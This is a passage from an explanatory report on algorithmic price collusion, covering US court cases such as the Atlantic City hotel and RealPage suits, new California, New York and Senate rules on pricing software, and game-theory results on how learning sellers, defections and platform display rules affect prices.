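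The Third Circuit wrote of these high rates that "we can think of no other explanation" than collusion. The figures in the complaint do not support so strong a statement. The guests alleged that in 2022 the hotels rented 5 per cent fewer rooms than in 2019 at rates 25 per cent higher, which would have raised room revenue by about 19 per cent. Higher combined revenue does not show that any one hotel would have gained by cutting its rates alone, which is what would make keeping them high irrational. US consumer prices also rose by about 14 per cent over those three years. One of the hotels, the Hard Rock, opened only in 2018, and its rates showed no clear trend while its occupancy mostly rose.

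At this stage the guests needed only to make plausible allegations, which they must now prove. The court stressed that it had made no finding about how the software works.

### RealPage and rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department and eight states sued the company in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their leases and occupancy and that its software used this data to recommend rents to all of them. Tenants had already filed their own suits, alleging that landlords followed the recommendations 80 to 90 per cent of the time, which RealPage disputed.

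The Justice Department proposed a settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage must:

- stop using competitors' private data when the software calculates a rent,
- train its models only on private data that is at least 12 months old,
- stop modelling local effects for any area smaller than a state,
- remove or redesign features that held back rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents,
- stop collecting private data through market surveys, and
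- accept a court-appointed monitor.

The government's case settled without a ruling on whether the landlords had formed an agreement. The tenants' suits went further on that question, since a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss the main one in December 2023. Holland & Knight (2026) contrast that suit with the hotel cases, which trial judges dismissed because the plaintiffs had not alleged that the software relied on pooled private data. Some landlords and tenants have since settled. According to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*, these settlements prevent five attorneys general from claiming damages for their residents, but the officials may still seek fines and court orders against RealPage and the landlords.

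A claim can fail even if it alleges that competitors pooled private data. In *Segal v. Amadeus IT Group, SA* (2025), a guest alleged that luxury hotels used a service called Demand360 to exchange private data on present and future demand, and charged more as a result. A judge in the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the complaint. Courts also differ on how to treat claims that survive. The Tennessee judge applied the rule of reason, while a judge in Washington State let tenants pursue a per se claim against Yardi, a competitor of RealPage.

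### Separate learners and steered learners

In all these cases, rivals send information to one supplier. Suppose instead that two sellers buy different programs, neither program sees the rival's private data, and their prices settle into the cycle 3, 3, 3, 8. A court applying Section 1 would have evidence of parallel prices and a possible motive. An economist could add that each seller would have earned more by charging 7 instead of 8. But nobody exchanged assurances or shared secrets, and the programs coordinated only through the public history of their prices. This is probably lawful under the current rules, and probably also under the EU's requirement of contact.

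No appeals court has decided such a case, and small changes in the facts could alter the outcome. Matching lists of prices, like those of Maiti and colleagues' scripted learners, would suggest a common plan. It is less clear how courts would treat two sellers that use the same language model. In Lee's experiment, every copy of Gemini opened at the same price without any shared data. Both appeals courts would probably see independent purchases of the same advice, since the Third Circuit accepted that firms may use identical pricing formulas as long as they do not collude on the prices. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a firm restrains trade when it gives an outside company binding control over its prices, and that question could matter here.

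It is even harder to find an agreement when a seller steers a rival's learning algorithm, because the rival does not know that anyone is steering it. Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers firms acting alone, but it requires monopoly power (or a dangerous probability of gaining it) and conduct that excludes competitors. A seller that leads its rival to higher prices makes the rival better off rather than excluding it.

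The closest Supreme Court precedent is *Brooke Group* (1993), which also supplied the first section's definition of tacit collusion. The cigarette maker Liggett claimed that a larger rival had sold generic cigarettes below cost to pressure Liggett into raising its prices. The court accepted that such a scheme was possible in theory but found it implausible, because firms without an agreement have only ambiguous signals to coordinate by. It also held that a plaintiff must show that the rival priced below cost. A learning algorithm responds to its rival's prices far more predictably than a tobacco company does, which weakens the argument about ambiguous signals. Most steering would still pass the cost rule, since a seller that draws its prices from the fixed spread, for example, never sells at a loss.

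In a pending case, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accuses Amazon of using an algorithm called Project Nessie to find products on which other shops would follow a price increase, and then raising those prices. According to Meher Sethi's *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), a judge let the claim proceed in 2024 but treated Nessie as the act of a single firm. On that view, the Sherman Act's ban on agreements does not apply, so the FTC must rely on its own statute against unfair methods of competition and show that Amazon intended to harm competition. Intent would be easier to prove if a seller's code first lowered its price to train a rival and then raised it than if its prices never responded to anything.

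### Whether algorithms should change the rule

Sethi, an economic analyst, argues that courts can handle these cases without a new statute. Courts tolerate tacit collusion between people because they cannot reliably distinguish it from competition and have no good way to stop it. In Sethi's view, neither problem applies to software, because experts can examine and test a program, and a judge can forbid a collusive one without setting prices or hiding public price information from sellers. Choosing such a program would be the extra element that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful "tacit agreement".

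Harrington reads the law differently. In his 2019 paper on artificial agents, he concludes that programs that learn to collude on their own do not break existing law, because their owners neither communicate nor reach an understanding. But a program's strategy can be examined in a way that a manager's cannot, so he proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms that reward rivals for high prices and punish them for low ones. Investigators could read the code or feed it different price histories and observe its responses. Sethi cites him among the scholars who look to the FTC's statute to fill the gap in the law, but argues that no such gap exists.

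The opposing view is that a firm that only maximises its own profit has done nothing a court could order it to stop. The Ninth Circuit took this position when it described profit-maximising prices as the way hotels compete. In the older debate over tacit collusion, Richard Posner argued as a scholar that a price increase is an offer which rivals accept by matching it, so tacit collusion is already an agreement. But as a judge he wrote the 2015 *Text Messaging* decision, which held that tacit collusion does not violate Section 1.

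Much depends on whether tests can tell the programs apart. Sethi proposes a test for each of three situations. If programmers wrote the pricing rules by hand, experts would look in the code for rules that depend on rivals' prices. If the programs learn, they would be run in a simulated market to see whether they settle on rewards and punishments. If firms share a supplier, the court would ask whether the average price its customers charge rises as more firms sign up.

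Testing sellers in a simulated market has the same weaknesses as forcing price cuts. Sellers that keep prices high without punishing anyone would pass, as they would under Harrington's prohibition, and competitive sellers that follow a rival's price down could fail. Q-learning sellers could also pass if the examiner paired them with an unfamiliar rival, since most of their collusion disappears until they adapt to it.

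The test for shared suppliers can also wrongly flag innocent firms. In Wu and Zeevi's example market, the competitive price is 1.56. If both sellers have been charging 1.20 out of habit, and one buys software that finds its best price against the rival's 1.20, that seller will charge 1.49. If the other buys the software too, both end up at 1.56. The average price among the software's customers rises from 1.49 to 1.56 as their number grows, although each program only competes. Had both sellers started at 1.80, that average would have fallen from 1.61 to 1.56. A court would therefore first have to know whether the sellers used to charge less than the competitive price, as casino-hotels that once discounted their rooms to attract gamblers may have done.

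The argument about remedies also differs between sellers. A court could order the two Q-learning sellers to use software that does not weigh their rivals' future reactions, and each could comply without knowing what the other does. A learner that faces a fixed spread has nothing to change because, as Hartline argues, any good pricing algorithm would make the same choice. Only its rival could lower prices, by undercutting. To order the rival to undercut, a court would have to decide what price it should charge, which Turner thought judges should avoid. A court could instead require the rival to keep its swap regret low, which would not involve naming a price, but no American court has adopted that standard.

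## Bans on data sharing, and ways to make high prices unstable

While American courts look for an agreement behind pricing software, some legislators have tried to regulate the software itself. California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in October 2025, and a bill in the US Senate would ban programs that use competitors' private data. All three measures mainly target software that rivals share, and they do little about separate programs that learn to charge high prices on their own.

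### California and New York

California's Assembly Bill 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and amends the Cartwright Act, the state's antitrust statute. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more firms that draws on competitor data to influence prices. *Business and Professions Code section 16729*, as published by Public.Law, prohibits a firm from using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing another firm into adopting a price that the algorithm recommends.

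The definition is broad and does not distinguish public from private data. It might cover two sellers that each run exponential weights on the other's posted prices, or two sellers that give the same language model a list of rivals' prices. But these sellers break the law only if they conspire or one coerces another firm, so the law does not apply to sellers that simply learn separately.

CalMatters' *AB 325* (2025) shows that earlier drafts of the bill went further. One would have banned any pricing algorithm that used private competitor data or was trained on it. Another would have made it illegal for a firm to set prices with a common pricing algorithm if it knew, or should have known, that another firm in California would do the same. That version could have covered two sellers that knowingly used the same language model, even without an agreement. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies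 Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) suggests that lawmakers dropped the ban on private data because they worried that an overly broad law might discourage innovation.

The part of the law that may help buyers most is a lower standard for complaints under the Cartwright Act, whether or not they involve algorithms. A complaint now needs only to make a conspiracy plausible. *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a letter to petrol companies from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, quotes the new rule that plaintiffs need not allege facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action". A buyer who noticed the prices 3, 3, 3, 8 might therefore get access to the sellers' programs and records more easily, but would still have to prove an agreement to win.

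The California Law Revision Commission has proposed extending the state's antitrust law to firms that act alone, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The proposal would need the legislature's approval. Depending on its final wording, it might cover a seller that steers a rival's learning algorithm.

New York's law applies only to residential rents. Multifamily Dive, a trade publication, reports that the governor signed it on 16 October 2025 and that it took effect in December, making New York the first state with such a ban. The law targets software that performs a "coordinating function". According to JD Supra's *New York Prohibits Use of Pricing Algorithms for Rent-Setting*, software performs this function if it collects rents, supply levels or lease information from two or more landlords or managers, processes the data by computer, and recommends rents or other lease terms.

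A program that learns only from one landlord's own leases is outside this definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers a program that also gathers the rents other landlords advertise, because the definition, as JD Supra gives it, is not limited to private data.

RealPage challenged the law in federal court. By the end of September 2026, a judge in Manhattan had granted a preliminary injunction that blocks the state from enforcing part of the law while the case continues. The judge found RealPage "marginally" likely to show that the law restricts speech protected by the First Amendment (Law360, *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*). The attorney general has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *NY Asks Court To Undo RealPage's Software Law Injunction*), and RealPage has opposed the request (Law360, *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*).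 Other laws against software that recommends prices could face the same First Amendment objection.

### The Senate bill

The U.S. Senate's *Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025* (S.232) would prohibit anyone from using or distributing a pricing algorithm that "uses, incorporates, or was trained with nonpublic competitor data". The minimum civil penalty would be $10,000 a day or the total price of everything sold with the algorithm. Senator Amy Klobuchar and eight colleagues introduced the bill in January 2025. In mid-2026, *S. 232 (119th) Bill Overview*, from the bill tracker PolicySoup, still listed it in the Judiciary Committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

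The bill would also change what plaintiffs have to prove. If two firms in the same or a related market used a program built on such data, a court would presume an illegal agreement. A firm that had not developed or distributed the program could overcome the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that it did not know about the data or could not reasonably have known. This would help the Atlantic City hotel guests, who allege that the software used each hotel's private data to advise rival hotels. It would probably not have helped the Las Vegas guests, who made no such claim.

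The ban would still allow separate learners, because rivals' posted prices are public and a seller's own sales are not competitor data. It could cover a language model trained on sellers' confidential queries, but Fish and colleagues found high prices even though they had kept their sellers' queries out of the training data.

| Situation | California | New York, for rents | S.232 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
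| A supplier pools rivals' private data to advise them | Illegal with conspiracy or coercion | Covered | Illegal |
| Rivals give the same language model only public prices | Illegal with conspiracy or coercion | Unclear | Legal |
| Separate learners use rivals' public prices | Legal without conspiracy or coercion | Unclear | Legal |
| Separate learners use only their own sales | Legal | Not covered | Legal |

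One part of the Senate bill does apply to separate learners. The Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission could demand a written report on any pricing algorithm within 30 days, and a senior executive would have to certify it under penalty of perjury. The report would explain how the program sets prices, what data it uses and whether a person reviews its decisions. It would not have to include the log of prices, probabilities and sales that the regret audit needs, so the agency might still not know whether the program's prices are competitive.

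A ban on private data is easier to enforce than a test of prices, because an agency needs to know only which data went into a program and does not have to estimate demand or costs. But the ban cannot prevent high prices that arise without shared data, as they did among the Q-learning sellers and most of the language models in earlier experiments.

### Why learners create useful information

Jason Hartline, Chang Wang and Chenhao Zhang argue in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that a broader ban, on every implicit exchange of information between algorithms, would also forbid good learning. Even when learners exchange no messages, a learner's own actions can come to reveal what the other learner is doing, and a learner with no swap regret uses that information.

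To state this precisely, they define an information-value-free equilibrium (IVFE). It is a correlated equilibrium in which no player earns more than it would from some fixed action:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\bigl[u_i(a)\bigr] \le \max_{a_i'}\, \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\bigl[u_i(a_i', a_{-i})\bigr] \quad \text{for every player } i.$$

In any correlated equilibrium, a player earns at least as much as the best fixed action would earn, so here the two amounts are equal. The advice a player receives may still contain information about the others' actions, but the player gains nothing from it. By contrast, in the record 3, 3, 3, 8, each seller earned 8.5 over the four rounds, when the best fixed price would have earned 8. Each seller earned the extra 0.5 because its own price was a clue to its rival's price.

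Every Nash equilibrium is an IVFE, because independent choices carry no information about each other. An algorithm given the whole game can find an IVFE quickly by solving one linear program for each pair of fixed actions, but Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that learners may be unable to reach one through play.

Their main example has one learner with three actions. What each action earns depends on a state that the learner does not control:

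| Learner's choice | Payoff in State 1 | Payoff in State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Action 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 |

The game lasts $T$ rounds, with State 1 in the first half and State 2 in the second. Always playing Action 1 loses $T/4$ in total. Always playing Action 2 or always playing Action 3 earns 0, so the best fixed action earns 0.

Now suppose the learner has no swap regret at all, whatever the states turn out to be. To simplify, ignore the small errors that a real learner would make. Its behaviour then follows in three steps:

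1. In the first half, it must play Action 1. It does not know that the state will change, and if State 1 continued, any other choice would leave it with regret.
2. In the second half, it may keep playing Action 1 for $t$ rounds. Action 1 then earns $T/4 - t$ in total. Action 3 would have earned 0 in those rounds, so $t$ can be at most $T/4$.
3. It cannot play Action 3 in the second half, because Action 2 would have earned 1 more each time. It therefore plays Action 2 in the remaining $T/2 - t$ rounds.

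The learner's total is

$$\frac{T}{4} - t + \left(\frac{T}{2} - t\right) = \frac{3T}{4} - 2t \ge \frac{T}{4}.$$

In a game of 1,000 rounds, the learner earns at least 250, while no fixed action earns more than 0. The learner earns more because its actions carry information about the state, since Action 2 appears only in State 2. That information adds at least 0.25 per round.

Multiplicative weights, which guarantees only low external regret, would earn about 0 in this game. It would stay with Action 1 until about round 750 and then move to Action 3, because Action 2's total payoff would still be low from its losses in the first half. It gains nothing from the information in its own actions because it never moves to Action 2. Rivals can exploit the same kind of failure when they steer such a learner.

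In the full theorem, a second learner takes the place of the changing state. Hartline, Wang and Zhang assume that this learner is smooth, meaning it abandons a slightly worse action gradually. Multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and gradient ascent are all smooth, as are their standard versions with no swap regret. In the calculation for multiplicative weights, the learner plays the worse of two actions in about 38 per cent of rounds in the first half and 19 per cent in the second. The other player can learn from this gradual shift. For any learner with no swap regret, there are games in which the record stays a fixed distance from every IVFE, and therefore from every Nash equilibrium, however long the game lasts.

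These games are carefully constructed, and they change with the number of rounds. The difference between the second learner's two actions shrinks as the run gets longer, so the learner is still shifting throughout the run. In a fixed game, it could eventually finish shifting. Many pricing markets are also more favourable than the theorem suggests. When two sellers of the same product have equal costs and no swap regret, each earns at most about one price step, so the information in their prices can be worth very little. The researchers acknowledge that their worst case may not be representative.

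The theorem is still a good argument against requiring algorithms to behave independently. A regulator that enforced such a rule literally could prohibit some of the learners that lead to competitive prices. But Hartline, Wang and Zhang overstate existing measures when they describe the California and New York laws as complete bans on algorithms. California's law applies only when there is a conspiracy or coercion, New York's concerns data from several landlords, and the Senate bill does not cover public prices.

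In the example, the learner gets its information from its own results, without a shared supplier, so the theorem doesn't justify pooling confidential data either. The researchers want stricter scrutiny of shared suppliers, common price recommendations and data flows that combine competitors' sensitive information.

### When one seller stops using its agent

Other remedies aim to make high prices hard to sustain, whatever data the sellers use. One possibility is that some sellers abandon their pricing agents. Collina and colleagues model this with $N$ sellers in the market where the seller with the lowest price makes every sale, costs are zero and buyers pay up to 1. The sellers' agents have reached an equilibrium of the repeated game, perhaps with every price at 1. One owner then starts setting prices by hand, with no external regret. Collina and colleagues call this a defection.

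Together the sellers earn at most 1 per round, so the defector, the least profitable seller, earns at most $1/N$ before defecting. Since the agents were in equilibrium, switching to another strategy cannot raise its profit noticeably, so it still earns at most about $1/N$ afterward.

Let $y$ be the lowest price among the other sellers. With no external regret, the defector could not have earned more than $1/N$ from any fixed price $p$, so $p \Pr(y > p) \le 1/N$. The integral used for the 2/e equilibrium then gives

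$$\text{average price} \le \mathbb{E}[y] \le \frac{1 + \ln N}{N},$$

apart from errors that vanish with more rounds and finer prices.

| Sellers | Highest possible average price after the least profitable seller defects |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.06 |

If the defector is instead a seller with at most the median profit, it originally earned at most $2/N$. The limit is then the same as in a market with half as many sellers, so with ten sellers it is 0.52 instead of 0.33.

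Collina and colleagues show that prices can stay this high. In their construction, every seller posts 1 until someone departs from that price. Only the next seller in a fixed order then responds, by drawing its prices from an equal revenue distribution between $1/N$ and 1, while the others keep posting 1. As with the fixed spread, a slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the defector's best choice. If all the other sellers drew prices from the distribution, the lowest draw would usually be small and buyers would pay much less.

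A harsher threat can therefore be better for buyers once someone defects. The price falls to 0 if the others respond by posting 0 forever, but only to about $1/N$, or 0.10 with ten sellers, if they all post $1/N$.

The effect of a defection depends on which seller defects. In another equilibrium, one seller posts a price just below 1 and makes every sale, while threats among the others keep them at 1. If the successful seller switches to a no-regret algorithm, it keeps posting the same price, so the market price barely changes. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators may gain more by requiring low regret from less profitable sellers. When several sellers defect, the exponential bound for no-regret sellers limits the price regardless of which ones they are.

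To use this remedy, a regulator would need to know which sellers earn relatively little, and would probably have to require them to switch, because a seller in equilibrium gains almost nothing by defecting and could lose all its profit if a harsh threat is carried out. Owners might still switch because they distrust the software. But setting prices by hand won't lower them if the person copies the going price out of habit. The laboratory evidence that Collina and colleagues cite is mixed. Two studies found higher prices as more sellers used AI agents, while another found that markets with both people and agents could have lower prices than markets with people alone.

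The remedy can also fail if the remaining agents learn who has defected and agree on new strategies. They could all post 1, let the defector make every sale just below that price, and threaten to punish any other agent that undercuts. Collina and colleagues prove that the price can then stay near 1 however many sellers there are. They state the theorem for two or more sellers, but this arrangement needs at least three. With only two, nobody can threaten the remaining agent, which would earn 0.37 from a fixed spread but nothing by posting 1.

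### More sellers

Competition authorities can block mergers or make it easier for new firms to enter. If all sellers have no external regret and offer the same product, the highest possible price falls exponentially with their number. Patient sellers that use threats are less affected. With $N$ sellers sharing the monopoly profit of 1, each earns $1/N$ per round. A seller that undercuts the others earns almost 1 once, and then nothing if a permanent price war follows. Undercutting does not pay if the seller's discount factor $\delta$ satisfies

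$$\frac{1/N}{1-\delta} \ge 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{N}.$$

A discount factor of 0.95, the usual value in the Q-learning experiments, is high enough for 20 sellers to sustain the monopoly price in theory. A program that changes its price every few minutes should have a discount factor much closer to 1, so in theory it could sustain that price with thousands of rivals. Groups that large would find it much harder to reach the monopoly price, however. In simulations, adding a few sellers reduced collusion only partly, and four Q-learning sellers still kept more than half of the possible gain from it.

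An authority therefore needs to know both how many new sellers will enter and how they will set their prices. Entrants that use the same language model as the existing sellers may open at the same high price. Even independent entrants may take a long time to bring prices down if the existing seller's algorithm learned to charge high prices while it was the only seller.

### Platforms that reward price cuts

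An online marketplace has another option, because it decides which sellers buyers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure to buyers when they cut their prices. The platform needs little information to apply these rules, since it already sees every posted price and does not have to know the sellers' costs.

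In the benchmark logit market, when both sellers charge 1.78, even the best price cut raises a seller's profit for the round only from about 0.32 to 0.35. If the platform instead shows buyers only the cheaper seller, or both when their prices are equal, a seller that goes just below 1.78 earns 0.55 because buyers see only that seller.

Showing buyers only the cheaper seller makes undercutting much more tempting, but it also makes a price war more damaging. The competitive price falls from 1.47 to the unit cost of 1, where neither seller makes a profit. If sellers respond to any cut by returning permanently to the competitive price, undercutting is profitable only for sellers with a discount factor below about 0.41, compared with 0.24 without the rule. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 could still keep the price at 1.78.

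The platform can deal with this by protecting a seller that cuts its price. Suppose it shows only that seller for a fixed period, whatever its rival does, and then a permanent price war follows. With a discount factor of 0.95, undercutting is profitable if the period lasts at least 18 rounds. More patient sellers would need longer protection. Johnson and colleagues concluded from simulations with Q-learning sellers that, to lower prices, a platform may need rules that depend on past behaviour and treat sellers unequally.

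A platform can also use a learning program to find such rules. *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero et al., 2022) trained one to choose which sellers to display to buyers. The program's rules prevented simulated sellers from colluding, even when the sellers' costs or behaviour differed from those in training. This approach requires a simulated market, which may leave out important features of the real one.

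Hiding sellers hurts buyers who prefer the hidden product. In the benchmark market, losing one of two equally good products is as bad for buyers as a price increase of about 0.17. Showing only one seller therefore helps buyers only if the price falls by more than that. If products differ in quality, a rule based on price alone may also favour the worse product.

The rule does not remove the need for good learning algorithms either. If only the cheaper seller is visible, that seller makes every sale in a market for similar products. In such a market, the external-regret guarantee alone does not keep two sellers' prices low.

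The platform may also prefer high prices. In the benchmark market, a platform that takes a percentage of revenue earns about 6 per cent more when both sellers charge 1.78 than when they charge the competitive price of 1.47. A platform that charges a fixed fee per sale earns about 12 per cent less at the higher price, so it has a reason to bring the price down.
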